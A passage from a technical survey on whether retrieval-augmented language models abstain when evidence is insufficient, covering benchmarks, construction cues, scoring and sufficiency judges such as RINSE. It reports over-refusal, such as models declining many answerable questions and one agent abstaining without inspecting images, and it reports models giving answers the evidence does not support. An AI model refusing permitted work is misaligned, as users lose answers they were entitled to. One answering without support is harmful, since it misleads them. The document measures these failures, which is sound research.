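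*CLADE* (2026) provides a finer test, using pages that give the broad category of an answer but not the answer itself, such as an animal's family when the question asks for its species. Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 83.8% of questions when the page contained nothing about the answer, but on 55.3% when it gave the category. The corresponding rates were 45.0% and 18.1% for OLMo 2, and 75.0% and 43.3% for Granite. The models often got these additional answers wrong. Part of the difference comes from the questions themselves, since Qwen2.5-7B also abstained less often on the category questions when it had no page. When the models had to write an answer instead of choosing from options, none produced the exact answer from a category page, but they gave the category in 17.5–45.0% of cases.

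The *Minecraft* experiments show the same tendency in a full retrieval system. Each question came with a short scene, such as a player riding a horse across the plains, which led the search towards familiar pages. When Thakur and colleagues removed the scene, correct abstention rose for all ten models they tested. When they rewrote the queries and re-sorted the passages to improve their relevance, correct abstention fell for all 12 models. Improving retrieval may therefore make a model less likely to abstain when evidence is still missing.

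### Telling the model to decline

The simplest remedy is to tell the model not to answer without evidence. In September 2026, Chen and colleagues instructed 12 open models to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer. They gave each model 300 cases with sufficient evidence and 300 with insufficient evidence, drawn from six datasets. The models still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the insufficient cases, averaging 63.6%. They also refused to answer up to 29.7% of the sufficient cases. The test counts every answer to an insufficient case, even a true one, so these rates measure how often models answer without support, not how often their answers are false.

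A model can score well on the insufficient cases simply by refusing often. Qwen3-0.6B answered fewer of them than Qwen3-8B did (53.7% against 61.3%), but it refused far more of the sufficient cases. Subtracting the answer rate on insufficient cases from the rate on sufficient ones shows how much the evidence affected the model's decision to answer. This difference is 16.6 percentage points for Qwen3-0.6B, 27.4 for Qwen3-8B and 39.6 for Qwen3-32B. The larger models were better at telling the cases apart, but Qwen3-32B still answered 48.7% of the insufficient ones.

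All 12 models are small by current standards, with 135 million to 32 billion parameters, but size doesn't fully explain their failures. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), a pilot study, used questions that the supplied material only partly covered. By default, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the uncovered parts, and Llama 3.1 8B about 90%. Adding one sentence that told them to stay within the material reduced these rates to 0% and 6%. Llama also began withholding answers to 7% of the parts that the material did cover.

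In the pilot, an instruction almost eliminated unsupported claims from an 8-billion-parameter model, but models of that size in Chen and colleagues' test usually did not follow a similar one. Much of the difference probably comes from the evidence, because Chen and colleagues built many of their insufficient cases by removing or replacing one needed passage and leaving the rest, which makes it hard to notice that anything is missing. The pilot was also small, with about 200 uncovered parts per model, and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged its own answers.

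### Frontier models

In *LIT-RAGBench*, Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues (2026) tested several leading models from 2025. They wrote 54 questions about fictional companies, products and people, so that no model could answer from its training data. For each question, they removed every passage that supported the answer and left others that shared keywords with the question. Six more questions had contradictory or cut-off passages. They instructed the models to indicate when they could not answer.

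On the English version of these 60 questions, Claude Sonnet 4 correctly withheld an answer 96.7% of the time, GPT-5 93.3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 88.3%. But Claude Sonnet 4 also declined 37.0% of the questions when the supporting passages were present, compared with 9.3% for each of the other two. GPT-5 was therefore better than Claude Sonnet 4 at distinguishing whether the evidence was present or missing.

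These results look far better than those of the 12 small models, but the test was easier because removing all the supporting evidence leaves a much more obvious gap than removing one of two passages. Even Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored 83.3% on this test in English. The test also had only 60 questions, so each one changes a score by almost two points.

*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested subtler flaws, which caused more trouble. The researchers took questions that leading models answered correctly and altered the question or passages to introduce one of six flaws, including missing information, contradiction and ambiguity. The model had to refuse and give the right reason for refusing. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 73.0% of the flawed cases with a single document but only 36.1% with several. DeepSeek-R1 did best on several documents, at 47.4%.

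Those scores don't mean the models answered all the other flawed cases. GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the flawed single-document cases, but it gave the right reason for refusing in just 54.1%. It also refused more than 60% of the questions it should have answered. Refusing for the wrong reason still works for a gate that only has to block an answer, but the reason matters more if the system uses it to decide what to search for next.

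The newest models have been tested on kinds of evidence other than passages, so the results only indirectly indicate how they handle passages. *EarthRecord* (2026) is a benchmark in which models use tools to answer questions about land changes from satellite images. Every answer field accepts "insufficient evidence", which is the correct response to 12 of the questions. In three attempts at each of these, GPT-6 Astra abstained all 36 times, Claude Opus 5.5 abstained 35 times, and Gemini 3 Flash abstained only five times.

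GPT-6 Astra achieved its perfect score partly by being generally cautious. It also abstained in 38.8% of its attempts at questions that required recognising something in the images, compared with 4.2% for Claude Opus 5.5. Astra usually abstained on these questions after only two or three tool calls and without viewing an image. It declined 25 of them on all three attempts, and Opus answered 12 of those 25 correctly every time. For those 12, the evidence was available and Astra stopped looking too early.

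*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) shows the opposite weakness. In an experiment it describes, Claude agents analysed scientific data and could choose the option that the data were insufficient. They never chose it with the original data, and they chose it in only 57% of runs when the experimenters removed the data they needed. They answered some of the other questions by eliminating options, which may lead to the right choice but doesn't provide evidence for it.

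Models also differ greatly in how often they decline to answer, for reasons unrelated to the evidence. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), a multiple-choice test on Arctic science, eight recent models abstained on between 0% and 63.0% of the questions when the correct option was present. Replacing that option with a wrong one raised their abstention rates by only about five percentage points on average. An abstention rate alone is therefore a poor measure of whether a model recognises missing evidence, and the same model also needs to be tested on matched cases where the evidence is present.

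### Products in use

Outside auditors can rarely run matched tests on commercial products, because they don't control the retrieved passages and often can't see them. They can still check whether the answers are true and whether the cited sources support them.

In 2025, Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford published *Hallucination-Free?*, an audit of legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. They gave the tools roughly 200 legal questions and checked the responses by hand. They counted a response as a hallucination if it was false or if it cited a source that did not support its claim. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, less often than GPT-4 without retrieval. Ask Practical Law AI, one of the tools, refused or gave an incomplete answer to more than 60% of the questions. It searches a narrower library than the others, so many of its refusals may have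 been appropriate.

The audit shows that a citation can point to a real source that doesn't support the claim. It can't reliably show how often the tools answered from insufficient evidence, because a tool that cites an unsupportive case may have found nothing better, or may have retrieved the right case and cited the wrong one. Telling these apart would require the vendor's record of the passages supplied to the model.

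*News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a 2025 study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, has the same limit. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 responses that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to news questions. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the responses and a serious sourcing problem, such as a missing or misleading attribution, in 31%. But an assistant that omitted an attribution may still have had a page that supported the claim. The 45% also includes problems unrelated to evidence, such as failing to separate opinion from fact.

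Auditors can better judge whether the evidence was sufficient if they supply the documents. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (Do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) compared retrieval services from OpenAI, Google and CustomGPT.ai. When the services answered, they were about equally accurate, at 98.0% for OpenAI, 97.5% for CustomGPT.ai and 97.0% for Google's Gemini. But CustomGPT.ai declined 11.1% of the questions, OpenAI 3.3% and Gemini 0.2%. Do Rosario founded CustomGPT.ai, so he has an interest in how the study treats abstention.

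Multiplying these rates shows that OpenAI answered about 1.9% of all questions wrongly, CustomGPT.ai 2.2% and Gemini 3.0%. CustomGPT.ai declined more than three times as many questions as OpenAI without giving fewer wrong answers. Its extra refusals would be justified only if its passages were insufficient for those questions, and the overall rates can't show whether they were.

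## Building tests with truly insufficient evidence

To tell whether a refusal was justified, researchers need test cases in which they already know whether the evidence is sufficient. Sufficient cases are easy to get, because many question-answering datasets mark the passages that support each answer. Researchers usually have to build the insufficient cases themselves, which tends to leave accidental differences, called construction cues, such as fewer passages. A system can pass the test by detecting one of these cues without judging the evidence.

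### Three ways to make evidence insufficient

Chen and colleagues illustrate the main methods with the *Parasite* question. Each method starts from the sufficient pair, the director and birth passages.

| Method | Question | Passages | Possible cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | When was *Parasite*'s director born? | Director | One passage instead of two |
| Substitution | When was *Parasite*'s director born? | Director and award | Patterns in the passages' wording |
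| Question swap | Where was *Parasite*'s director born? | Director and birth | The question's wording |

Cases like these predate RAG. FEVER included them in 2018 under its "not enough information" label. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that uses question swaps. Earlier datasets had generated their unanswerable questions automatically, which made them easy to spot. For SQuAD 2.0, crowdworkers wrote more than 50,000 unanswerable questions that resemble answerable ones. A strong system that scored 86% F1 on the previous version, where every question had an answer, scored 66% on the new one.

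Test builders can also delete part of a passage. In *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022) removed single phrases or sentences from the evidence for a claim while keeping the text fluent. They then asked annotators whether the missing part mattered, since evidence can remain sufficient after a deletion. Fact-checking models detected missing dates 63% of the time, but missing adverbial modifiers only 21% of the time.

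A model's score on insufficient cases depends on what the researchers removed and how. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) argues that the way researchers build these cases determines what they can claim a model learned from them.

### How construction gives away the label

Chen and colleagues measure cues with pairwise accuracy. They compare each sufficient case with each insufficient case from the same group, such as all the cases built from one question. Pairwise accuracy is the share of these comparisons in which the sufficient case gets the higher score. Ties count as half, and guessing gives 0.5. Suppose a scorer gives a question's sufficient evidence set 0.8 and its two insufficient sets 0.5 and 0.8. The first comparison is correct and the second is a tie, so the pairwise accuracy is 1.5 out of 2, or 0.75.

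A crude property such as the number of passages can also serve as the score. If its result is well above 0.5, the test contains a cue left by the way it was built.

| Test | Crude score | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 passages with unrelated questions | Share of the question's words found in the passage | 0.993 |
| SQuAD 2.0 passages with near-miss questions | Share of the question's words found in the passage | 0.573 |
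| IIRC | Number of passages | 0.891 |
| HotpotQA with a substituted passage | Number of passages | 0.500 |
| HotpotQA with a substituted passage | Question words covered by the worst-matching passage | 0.941 |

The first two rows show why the crowdworkers' near misses matter. Counting shared words separates answerable questions from unrelated ones almost perfectly, but it barely works on unanswerable questions written about the same passage. Those questions still contain a weaker cue that they are unanswerable, since a classifier given only the question scored 0.607.

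In IIRC, a dataset about incomplete information, each question comes with its own evidence, and the sufficient sets usually contain more passages. Replacing a passage with a distractor in HotpotQA removes passage count as a cue because both sets are the same size. But the distractor typically has little to do with the question. When rare words are given more weight, it covered a median of 4.6% of the question's wording, compared with 44.8% for the passage it replaced. A scorer can therefore identify the insufficient set from one badly matching passage.

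Chen and colleagues tried to hide this cue by adding the same 20 passages to both sets. The worst-matching passage was then usually one of the additions, so the two sets tied in 97.9% of pairs and the cue's score fell to 0.510. But other cues remained, because a classifier trained on the words of the passages, without the question, still scored 0.743.

### Traces of editing

A more careful substitution changes one name instead of a whole passage. In the *Parasite* example, the director passage would stay the same, but the birth passage would give 1969 as Greta Gerwig's birth year. The passages would no longer connect, though almost all their words would be unchanged.

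In *ChainCheck*, Han, Kang and colleagues (2026) compared this method with deletion on MuSiQue. A classifier that used only surface features, such as word overlap and length, scored 0.922 when they deleted one hop and 0.568 when they changed a name. But the changed passage may read oddly, especially to a language model that has learned when Gerwig was born. On 2,214 pairs from HotpotQA, Han and colleagues had a language model rate how probable the wording of each passage was. These ratings scored 0.997, even though the model was given only one passage at a time and so could not have detected that the link was broken.

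A control version changes the name in both passages, which leaves traces of editing but keeps the evidence sufficient. A system that responded only to missing links would rank the original above this version half the time. On MuSiQue, systems trained on the ordinary pairs ranked the original higher 81% to 94% of the time, so much of what they had learned was to detect editing.

In a stricter test on HotpotQA, each edited passage appeared equally often in sets with intact and broken links, so a scorer that rates passages separately and adds up the ratings can't beat chance. All 11 systems beat chance, favouring the intact sets in 81% to 98% of comparisons. They evidently responded to mismatched names as well as to editing. This doesn't show multi-hop reasoning, because a simple program that checks whether the name in one passage matches the title of the other gets a perfect score.

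Researchers can avoid edits by using the passages that retrievers return. Chen and colleagues collected 3,149 pairs in which BM25 and a dense retriever each returned five passages for the same question, but only one retriever found all the marked supporting passages. The remaining cue is which retriever produced the set. Always choosing the dense retriever's set scored 0.796 on HotpotQA and 0.340 on MuSiQue. The labels are also less certain, since a set missing a marked passage might state the same fact in another passage.

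### Five evidence conditions

Qiu and colleagues built a pilot test for SURE-RAG from SciFact, a set of scientific claims with marked evidence, and removed or replaced the evidence to create insufficient cases. The test contained severe cues to the right answers. They tried four baselines that each used only one kind of information. The baseline using only the claim reached 92% of SURE-RAG's score, while those using only length, evidence or word overlap reached 121%, 129% and 141%. The pilot therefore couldn't show that SURE-RAG was judging sufficiency, and they kept it only as a cautionary example.

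The main benchmark, HotpotQA-RAG v3, has 4,026 examples made from 900 HotpotQA questions. Each example contains a question, a drafted answer and an evidence set in one of five conditions.

| Condition | Evidence and answer | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Full | All the needed facts, plus distractors | Supported |
| Partial | At least one needed fact missing | Insufficient |
| Hard insufficient | Closely related passages without the needed relation or reasoning step | Insufficient |
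| Irrelevant | Distractors only | Insufficient |
| Natural refutation | The original supporting facts, with an altered answer | Refuted |

They created the altered answers by changing names, numbers or dates, or by turning yes into no. They banned answers that just put "not" before the original, because the word would have been an obvious cue. GPT-4o agreed that the evidence refuted the altered answer in 260 of 300 sampled cases, so about 13% of the refuted labels may be wrong.

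The main measure on this benchmark is Macro-F1. For each label, precision is the share of a system's uses of the label that are correct, and recall is the share of the cases with that label that it finds. F1 combines them as

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the labels' F1 scores, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. For example, a baseline that always chooses "insufficient" finds every insufficient case, giving a recall of 1, but only about 38% of its choices are correct. Its F1 is about 0.555 for that label and 0 for the other two, so its Macro-F1 is 0.185, about half its accuracy.

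A baseline that used only word overlap reached a Macro-F1 of 0.610, which is 68% of SURE-RAG's score. This is a large improvement on the SciFact pilot, but a system can still get much of a good score without judging sufficiency. The benchmark's passages also come with retrieval scores attached during construction. SURE-RAG did worse without these scores, so they may have been another cue.

### Removing a fact from the whole collection

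When a system runs its own searches, removing a passage from one evidence set isn't enough to make a question unanswerable, because the system may find the same fact elsewhere in the collection. For Certify, Zhang and Sun therefore pair each question with an unanswerable twin, which is the same question asked after they delete the deciding evidence from the whole collection.

They began with 1,000 questions from MuSiQue and 1,000 from 2WikiMultiHopQA, another multi-hop dataset. To make each question's twin with insufficient evidence, they deleted the passage or passages supporting a fact needed for the answer. They then searched for the fact again, had a language model read the top 30 results, and deleted up to three more passages that stated it. If more than three of the results stated the fact, they dropped the question.

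The last step, a memory filter, dropped a question if either of two Qwen3 models answered it correctly without any passages in five attempts. The *Parasite* question would probably fail it. The filter removed 447 questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA and 120 from MuSiQue, leaving 529 and 826 pairs.

The filter changes what the test covers, because it removed most of the yes-or-no comparisons that a model can guess. It is also specific to the models used for filtering. The model behind Search-R1, a search agent in the comparison, could still answer 53 of the 427 2WikiMultiHopQA test questions from memory.

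Zhang and Sun used Gemini 2.5 Flash to check the deletions, and estimated that the fact they meant to delete remained in 2.6% of the 2WikiMultiHopQA twins and 4.6% of the MuSiQue twins. One of them labelled a sample by hand without seeing the model's results, which gave estimates of 0.3% and 2.3%. A classifier using only length could not distinguish the twins from the originals.

These collections had only 6,119 and 11,656 passages. Zhang and Sun repeated the procedure with 21 million Wikipedia passages, deleting every passage in the top 50 results that stated the fact. The fact still remained in the collection for at least 20.6% of the 2WikiMultiHopQA twins and 52.1% of the MuSiQue twins. In a collection that large, a system that answers a supposedly unanswerable question may have found real evidence.

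### Why use invented news

Another way to keep models from answering from memory is to ask about events that never happened, as Glockner, Jiang and colleagues (2025) do in *NeoQA*. They began by showing that tests based on real news become less useful over time. They gave GPT-4 Turbo multiple-choice news quizzes without documents, and it did better on older quizzes because it had learned about many of the events in training. A newer model would probably know even more of the answers.

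For their own test, the researchers had GPT-4o write 15 fictional timelines of ten events each, along with news articles and questions about them. To keep the plots from following real events, they had it propose several incompatible continuations after each event and picked one at random. They also checked the invented names against Wikipedia to avoid well-known real ones.

Each event consists of 20 to 30 single-sentence facts. Every question and article is linked to particular facts, so the researchers can make the evidence insufficient by withholding articles linked to the facts a question needs. They discarded 42.5% of the answerable questions because GPT-4o could not answer them from the linked facts alone. The majority view of three human annotators matched the labels in 94% of 350 sampled cases.

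Invented events let researchers distinguish guessing from remembering. A generator that answers "1969" from the birth passage alone may have remembered who directed *Parasite* or picked the only year available. In NeoQA, a model can't have remembered the connecting fact. Models did worst when the answer was present but the connecting fact was missing. In 69.7% to 90.7% of these errors, they still gave the original answer.

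A model can still guess well when the articles are fictional. Without seeing any articles, GPT-4 Turbo answered 53.6% of the four-option multi-hop questions correctly, compared with 25% expected by chance. On questions about the time between two events, it scored 24.4%. Glockner and colleagues suspect that the multi-hop questions contain subtle patterns because a language model wrote them.

NeoQA also has fewer size cues than most deletion tests. Its evidence sets range from one to 120 passages, and Chen and colleagues found that passage count scored only 0.563. But when they selected 832 pairs with equal numbers of supporting passages, they created a new size cue, because the sufficient set was smaller in 831 of them. A small model asked whether the evidence was enough scored 0.112 on these pairs, far below chance, perhaps because it favoured larger sets.

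Replacing the names in real passages takes less work than inventing a world. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) does this for 2,391 questions, each with an answerable, an unanswerable and a conflicting version. It presents the result as a diagnostic test that can't replace realistic ones. Han and colleagues' findings suggest that all three versions should contain the same replaced names, so that a model can't infer the label from traces of editing.

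### Scoring a system that can decline

Suppose a system is tested on ten answerable questions and an unanswerable version of each. It answers eight of the answerable questions, six correctly, and three of the unanswerable ones, one correctly from memory.

Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, here 11 out of 20, or 55%. Selective risk is the share of those answers that are bad. If "bad" means wrong, the system gave two bad answers to originals and two to twins, so the risk is 4 out of 11, or 36%. Qiu and colleagues instead call an answer bad whenever the evidence doesn't support it. This adds the twin answered correctly from memory and raises the risk to 5 out of 11, or 45%.

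A system can usually lower its risk by answering fewer questions, so risks are comparable only at the same coverage. "Risk at 30% coverage" here would mean the share of bad answers among the six questions the system was most confident about.

Zhang and Sun use decision accuracy, which counts correct answers to originals and abstentions on twins as successes. The example system answers six originals correctly and abstains on seven twins, so its decision accuracy is 13 out of 20, or 65%. A system that always abstained would fail on every original and succeed on every twin, scoring 50%.

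Nine of the eleven systems that Zhang and Sun compared with Certify scored below this 50% baseline on both 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. One search agent answered 83.1% of the 2WikiMultiHopQA twins and had a decision accuracy of 32.1%. But the baseline is 50% only because half the questions are unanswerable. If only one in ten were, always abstaining would score 10%.

Glockner and colleagues prefer to score models by the harmonic mean, $2au/(a+u)$, of their accuracy on answerable cases, $a$, and on unanswerable cases, $u$. A model that always abstains has $a = 0$ and so scores 0. In a small sample of NeoQA's multi-hop questions, GPT-4 Turbo answered 88% correctly with full evidence but correctly declined only 25.3% with evidence missing. Its harmonic mean is 39.3%, while its ordinary average is 56.7%, above the 50% that a model would get by always abstaining.

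Pairwise accuracy avoids this problem because it doesn't involve a decision to answer, but for the same reason it can't show that a gate will work. If a scorer gives one question's sufficient and insufficient sets 0.4 and 0.3, and another's 0.9 and 0.8, its pairwise accuracy is perfect. Yet any threshold low enough to accept the first sufficient set also accepts the second insufficient one. The measure also penalizes judges that output only yes or no. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, a frontier model gave both sets the same label in 26% to 57% of pairs, and each tie earned half a point.

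### Checklist for a reported result

- How did the researchers make the evidence insufficient? A high score on unrelated questions is weak evidence that a system can handle near misses.
- How well do crude baselines do? The useful comparison is with the best score available from the question alone, the passages alone, word overlap or passage count, since this may be far above chance.
- Did anyone check the labels? The missing fact should not appear elsewhere in the evidence or, if the system can search, elsewhere in the collection.
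- Could the tested model have answered from memory? A filter based on a different model gives only partial protection.
- Do the training and test examples share documents? Han and colleagues found that only 1,424 of MuSiQue's 2,417 validation examples had no documents in common with its training set.
- What counts as a bad answer, and at what coverage? A low risk may come from answering only a few easy questions.
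- What would always abstaining score? The share of unanswerable questions in the test should also be close to the share expected in use.
- Does the result hold on independent data? In the first two datasets that Han and colleagues used, their main untrained judge responded more strongly to broken links than to editing. On 2,276 new HotpotQA pairs, they could no longer find a clear difference.

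## Judging the evidence before an answer is written

A sufficiency judge is a model that decides whether an evidence set is enough to answer a question. It can do this before the generator runs, or it can check a draft answer afterward. Chen and colleagues argue for judging first, because whether passages answer a question depends only on the question and the passages. The operator can then use the same judge with any generator, including a commercial model that only its vendor can retrain.

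The alternative is to check the generator's output for signs of uncertainty, but a generator can give high confidence to an answer that the evidence doesn't support. Chen and colleagues tested four such signals: the model's estimate that its answer is true, whether any passage entails the answer, whether repeated attempts agree, and the probability of the least likely token. On NeoQA, the benchmark of invented news, all four ranked sufficient evidence above insufficient evidence only slightly more often than chance (0.503 to 0.520 pairwise accuracy). The drafts came from a model with only 1.5 billion parameters, so a stronger generator might give better signals.

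Judging the evidence first also saves the computing time of generating an answer when the system refuses. In one set of timings, models with 7 to 32 billion parameters took a median of 150 to 855 milliseconds to write an answer of at most 24 tokens. But the judge has to run on every question, including those it lets through, so it saves computing time overall only if it uses much less than the generator.

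Memory can still affect these judges, because many of them are language models. A judge that sees only the passage with Bong Joon-ho's birth year might accept it as sufficient because it remembers who directed *Parasite*. Some designs deliberately take memory into account. *RCL* (2026) adds a check between retrieval and code generation, because retrieved code can closely match a request but omit functions that the new code must call. Its score combines how much of the required network of function calls the retrieved code covers with an estimate of how far the request depends on things the generator is unlikely to know. The check sends low-scoring requests to another search or a human reviewer.

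### A language model as the judge

Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro with a long prompt as the judge to sort their data. The model receives the question, the passages and a date, which matters for questions about "this year". The prompt tells it to list the smaller questions it would need to settle, including any assumptions hidden in the original question and any arithmetic. It then answers them one by one, writes an explanation and outputs 1 for sufficient or 0 for insufficient.

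The prompt's one worked example asks when the publisher of *Roald Dahl's Guide to Railway Safety* ceased to exist. One passage names the British Railways Board as the publisher, and another says the board operated from 1963 to 2001. The example explanation combines these facts to reach the answer, 2001, and labels the evidence sufficient. The judge may therefore write out the answer itself before the generator runs, and its reasoning can easily be longer than the answer it is meant to save the generator from writing.

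Joren and colleagues tested the judge on their 115 hand-labelled cases, whose questions come from four standard datasets. They also tested FLAMe, a smaller judge with 24 billion parameters, and two methods that need the reference answer. One was an entailment model, and the other searched the passages for the answer's wording. The error counts below follow from their published precision and recall.

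| Method | Needs the reference answer | Accuracy | Insufficient cases accepted | Sufficient cases rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, one example | No | 93.0% | 4 | 4 |
| FLAMe | No | 87.8% | 10 | 4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, no example | No | 87.0% | 7 | 8 |
| Entailment model | Yes | 82.6% | 3 | 17 |
| Search for the answer's wording | Yes | 80.9% | 7 | 15 |

For a gate, accepting insufficient evidence is usually a worse error than rejecting sufficient evidence. FLAMe made the worse error more than twice as often as Gemini given an example, although their overall accuracy differed by only five percentage points. The entailment model accepted insufficient evidence least often but rejected sufficient evidence most often, even though Joren and colleagues chose its cut-off to maximize F1 on these same 115 cases.

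Searching for the answer's wording did better than one might expect from such a crude method. One weakness is that it misses passages that justify an answer without stating it. Rashtchian and Juan give the example of a question about how many food allergens require labelling in the United States. The answer is nine, and the supporting page lists them in a table, so a reader can count them.

The 93% figure is imprecise because it comes from only 115 cases. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 87% to 96%. The judge accepted the evidence in 4 of the roughly 53 cases where it was insufficient, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 18%. The gain from adding the worked example is seven cases. The models are also old (this version of Gemini came out in May 2024), and newer ones would probably do better on the same cases.

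Google has since moved away from judging the passages alone. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a "Sufficient Context Agent" that reads the request, the passages and a rough draft. If a doctor asks about a patient's medication, diet and allergic reactions and the passages cover only the first two, the agent reports that the allergies are missing and suggests what to search for. The whole system answered 90.1% of questions correctly on a multi-hop benchmark when it also had to pick the right document collection out of four. This figure doesn't measure how accurate the agent's judgments are, because the system also plans its searches and rewrites its queries.

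### Why relevance scores are poor substitutes

Many RAG systems already score passages for relevance, so reusing those scores to check sufficiency would be convenient. Chen and colleagues tested four such methods on six datasets. UPR measures how probable the question's wording is given a passage. The evaluator from CRAG grades each passage as correct, incorrect or ambiguous, and the one from Self-RAG compares the labels "relevant" and "irrelevant". RAGAS measures the share of sentences that a model picks out as necessary for the answer. Their average pairwise accuracies were 0.721 for UPR, 0.632 for CRAG, 0.746 for Self-RAG and 0.551 for RAGAS.

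UPR, CRAG and Self-RAG score passages separately. For their comparison, Chen and colleagues used the highest passage score for the whole set, though the original systems use their relevance grades differently. The highest score doesn't have to fall when the award passage replaces the birth passage, because the director passage is still there. This fits the three methods' scores of 0.609 to 0.712 on HotpotQA, where a needed passage had been replaced in this way. On questions about a single passage from a new Wikipedia article, Self-RAG and UPR scored 0.939 and 0.946.

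Retraining the retriever only partly solves the problem. Tian and colleagues trained retrievers to distinguish tables that answer a question from those that merely resemble it. This helped, but how much depended strongly on the kind of tables used in training. Ordinary retrieval training didn't make retrievers comparably good at this distinction, and simply combining the two kinds of training didn't preserve the benefits of both.

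### How RINSE scores an evidence set

In September 2026, Chen and colleagues published RINSE ("Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence"), a method meant to judge whether the evidence is sufficient, using models small enough to run locally on every question. It adds up three scores, each intended to detect a different kind of gap in the evidence, and none of them requires generating text.

The first score, content coverage, is meant to detect when the evidence leaves out part of the question. RINSE splits the question into windows of four word pieces, each starting two pieces after the previous one. For each window, it finds the best match in the passages, using a count of shared words that gives rare words more weight and a small neural model with 118 million parameters. Each match must come from a single source, so fragments of unrelated documents can't jointly cover a window. A small trained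 formula then turns the pattern of good and bad matches into one number. For the *Parasite* question, the window containing "director born" should match the birth passage better than the award passage.

The second score is meant for passages that are on topic but don't contain an answer. In each passage, a 125-million-parameter model finds the text most likely to answer the question and compares its score with the score for "no answer". The set's score is the largest margin between the two scores in any passage. Chen and colleagues trained this model on about 91,000 examples built from Natural Questions. They made most of the negative examples by replacing the sentences that contained the answer with other text on the same topic. Training took 12 minutes on one GPU.

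The third score is meant for answers spread across passages. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, processes the question and the five most relevant passages together. RINSE then takes the list of numbers that the model computes for the last token at its 17th layer, rather than prompting the model for a verdict. Chen and colleagues had computed such lists for training examples with sufficient and insufficient evidence and taken the average difference between the two groups. The score is the dot product of this average difference and the new list, scaled to a standard length. A high score means that the model's internal state resembles those produced by sufficient evidence.

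The same model does much worse when simply asked whether the evidence suffices, scoring 0.540 on average with the prompt by Joren and colleagues and taking a median of 5.6 seconds. Using a shorter prompt and comparing the model's probabilities of answering "yes" and "no" gave 0.664, while using its internal state gave 0.744. The model's internal numbers therefore seem to carry information about sufficiency that is missing from its stated verdict, though the internal-state method also benefits from the labelled examples used to find the right direction.

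All three scores tend to rise with the number of passages. With 100 passages, for instance, there are many chances that one will happen to contain something that looks like an answer. RINSE corrects for this before adding the scores:

$$s(q,E) = \sum_{r} \frac{h_r(q,E) - c_r(|E|) - \mu_r}{\sigma_r}$$

Here $h_r$ is the raw score of type $r$ for question $q$ and evidence set $E$, and $c_r(|E|)$ is the score expected from the number of passages alone. The mean $\mu_r$ and standard deviation $\sigma_r$ put the three corrected scores on the same scale, and the scores then count equally. Within the range of the training data, the expected score is $c_r(|E|) = \alpha_r + \beta_r \log(1+|E|)$, where $\alpha_r$ and $\beta_r$ are fitted to the training examples.

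The training sets had at most 22 passages, but NeoQA's have up to 120. To extend the correction for the second and third scores, Chen and colleagues padded training examples with 5 to 100 passages from other questions, which changes a set's size but not its label. Scores grew more slowly in large sets than the formula predicts, so the formula would have penalised those sets too heavily. Extending the correction this way and training the third score on the same five passages it is given in use raised the NeoQA result from 0.673 to 0.773. They had compared ways of extending the correction on separate NeoQA questions, so the dataset was not entirely unfamiliar.

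### Where it works and where it fails

For each dataset they tested on, Chen and colleagues used the other datasets to fit the parts of RINSE that learn from sufficiency labels. They compared RINSE with ten earlier methods and with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, which they gave the prompt by Joren and colleagues. The table shows pairwise accuracy for RINSE, Luna and the two best earlier methods.

| Dataset and how it varies the evidence or question | RINSE | GPT-6 Luna | Self-RAG | UPR |
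|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0, question swap | 0.684 | 0.799 | 0.752 | 0.699 |
| IIRC, sets supplied with the dataset | 0.926 | 0.813 | 0.688 | 0.541 |
| NeoQA, deletion | 0.773 | 0.676 | 0.644 | 0.699 |
| HotpotQA, substitution | 0.853 | 0.764 | 0.696 | 0.712 |
| MuSiQue, substitution | 0.813 | 0.788 | 0.759 | 0.731 |
| New Wikipedia articles, question swap | 0.973 | 0.864 | 0.939 | 0.946 |
| Average | 0.837 | 0.784 | 0.746 | 0.721 |

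RINSE's large lead on IIRC should be discounted, because sufficient sets there usually have more passages. On the 414 pairs with equal numbers of passages, RINSE scored 0.773 and Luna 0.774. When similar checks removed one accidental cue each from HotpotQA, MuSiQue and NeoQA, RINSE still led by seven to eleven points.

RINSE does worst on SQuAD 2.0, where the unanswerable questions reuse the passage's words, so nearly every part of them matches something in it. Content coverage alone scored only 0.579, and leaving it out would have raised RINSE from 0.684 to 0.716. On NeoQA, the second score, which is based on looking for a possible answer, is no better than chance (0.508) because the remaining articles are full of names and dates that could be answers. Content coverage alone (0.799) does better than the full sum.

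The scores match the gaps they were designed to detect less closely than intended. The internal-state score, intended for answers spread across passages, was the best of the three on SQuAD 2.0, where each question has a single passage. Content coverage was the best on HotpotQA and MuSiQue, which require combining passages. The sum of the three scores is still the safest choice for an operator who doesn't know which gaps to expect. Removing any one score lowered the average, to between 0.779 and 0.817, and no single score did better than 0.583 on its worst dataset. An operator with labelled examples from one kind of document might do better by choosing among the scores.

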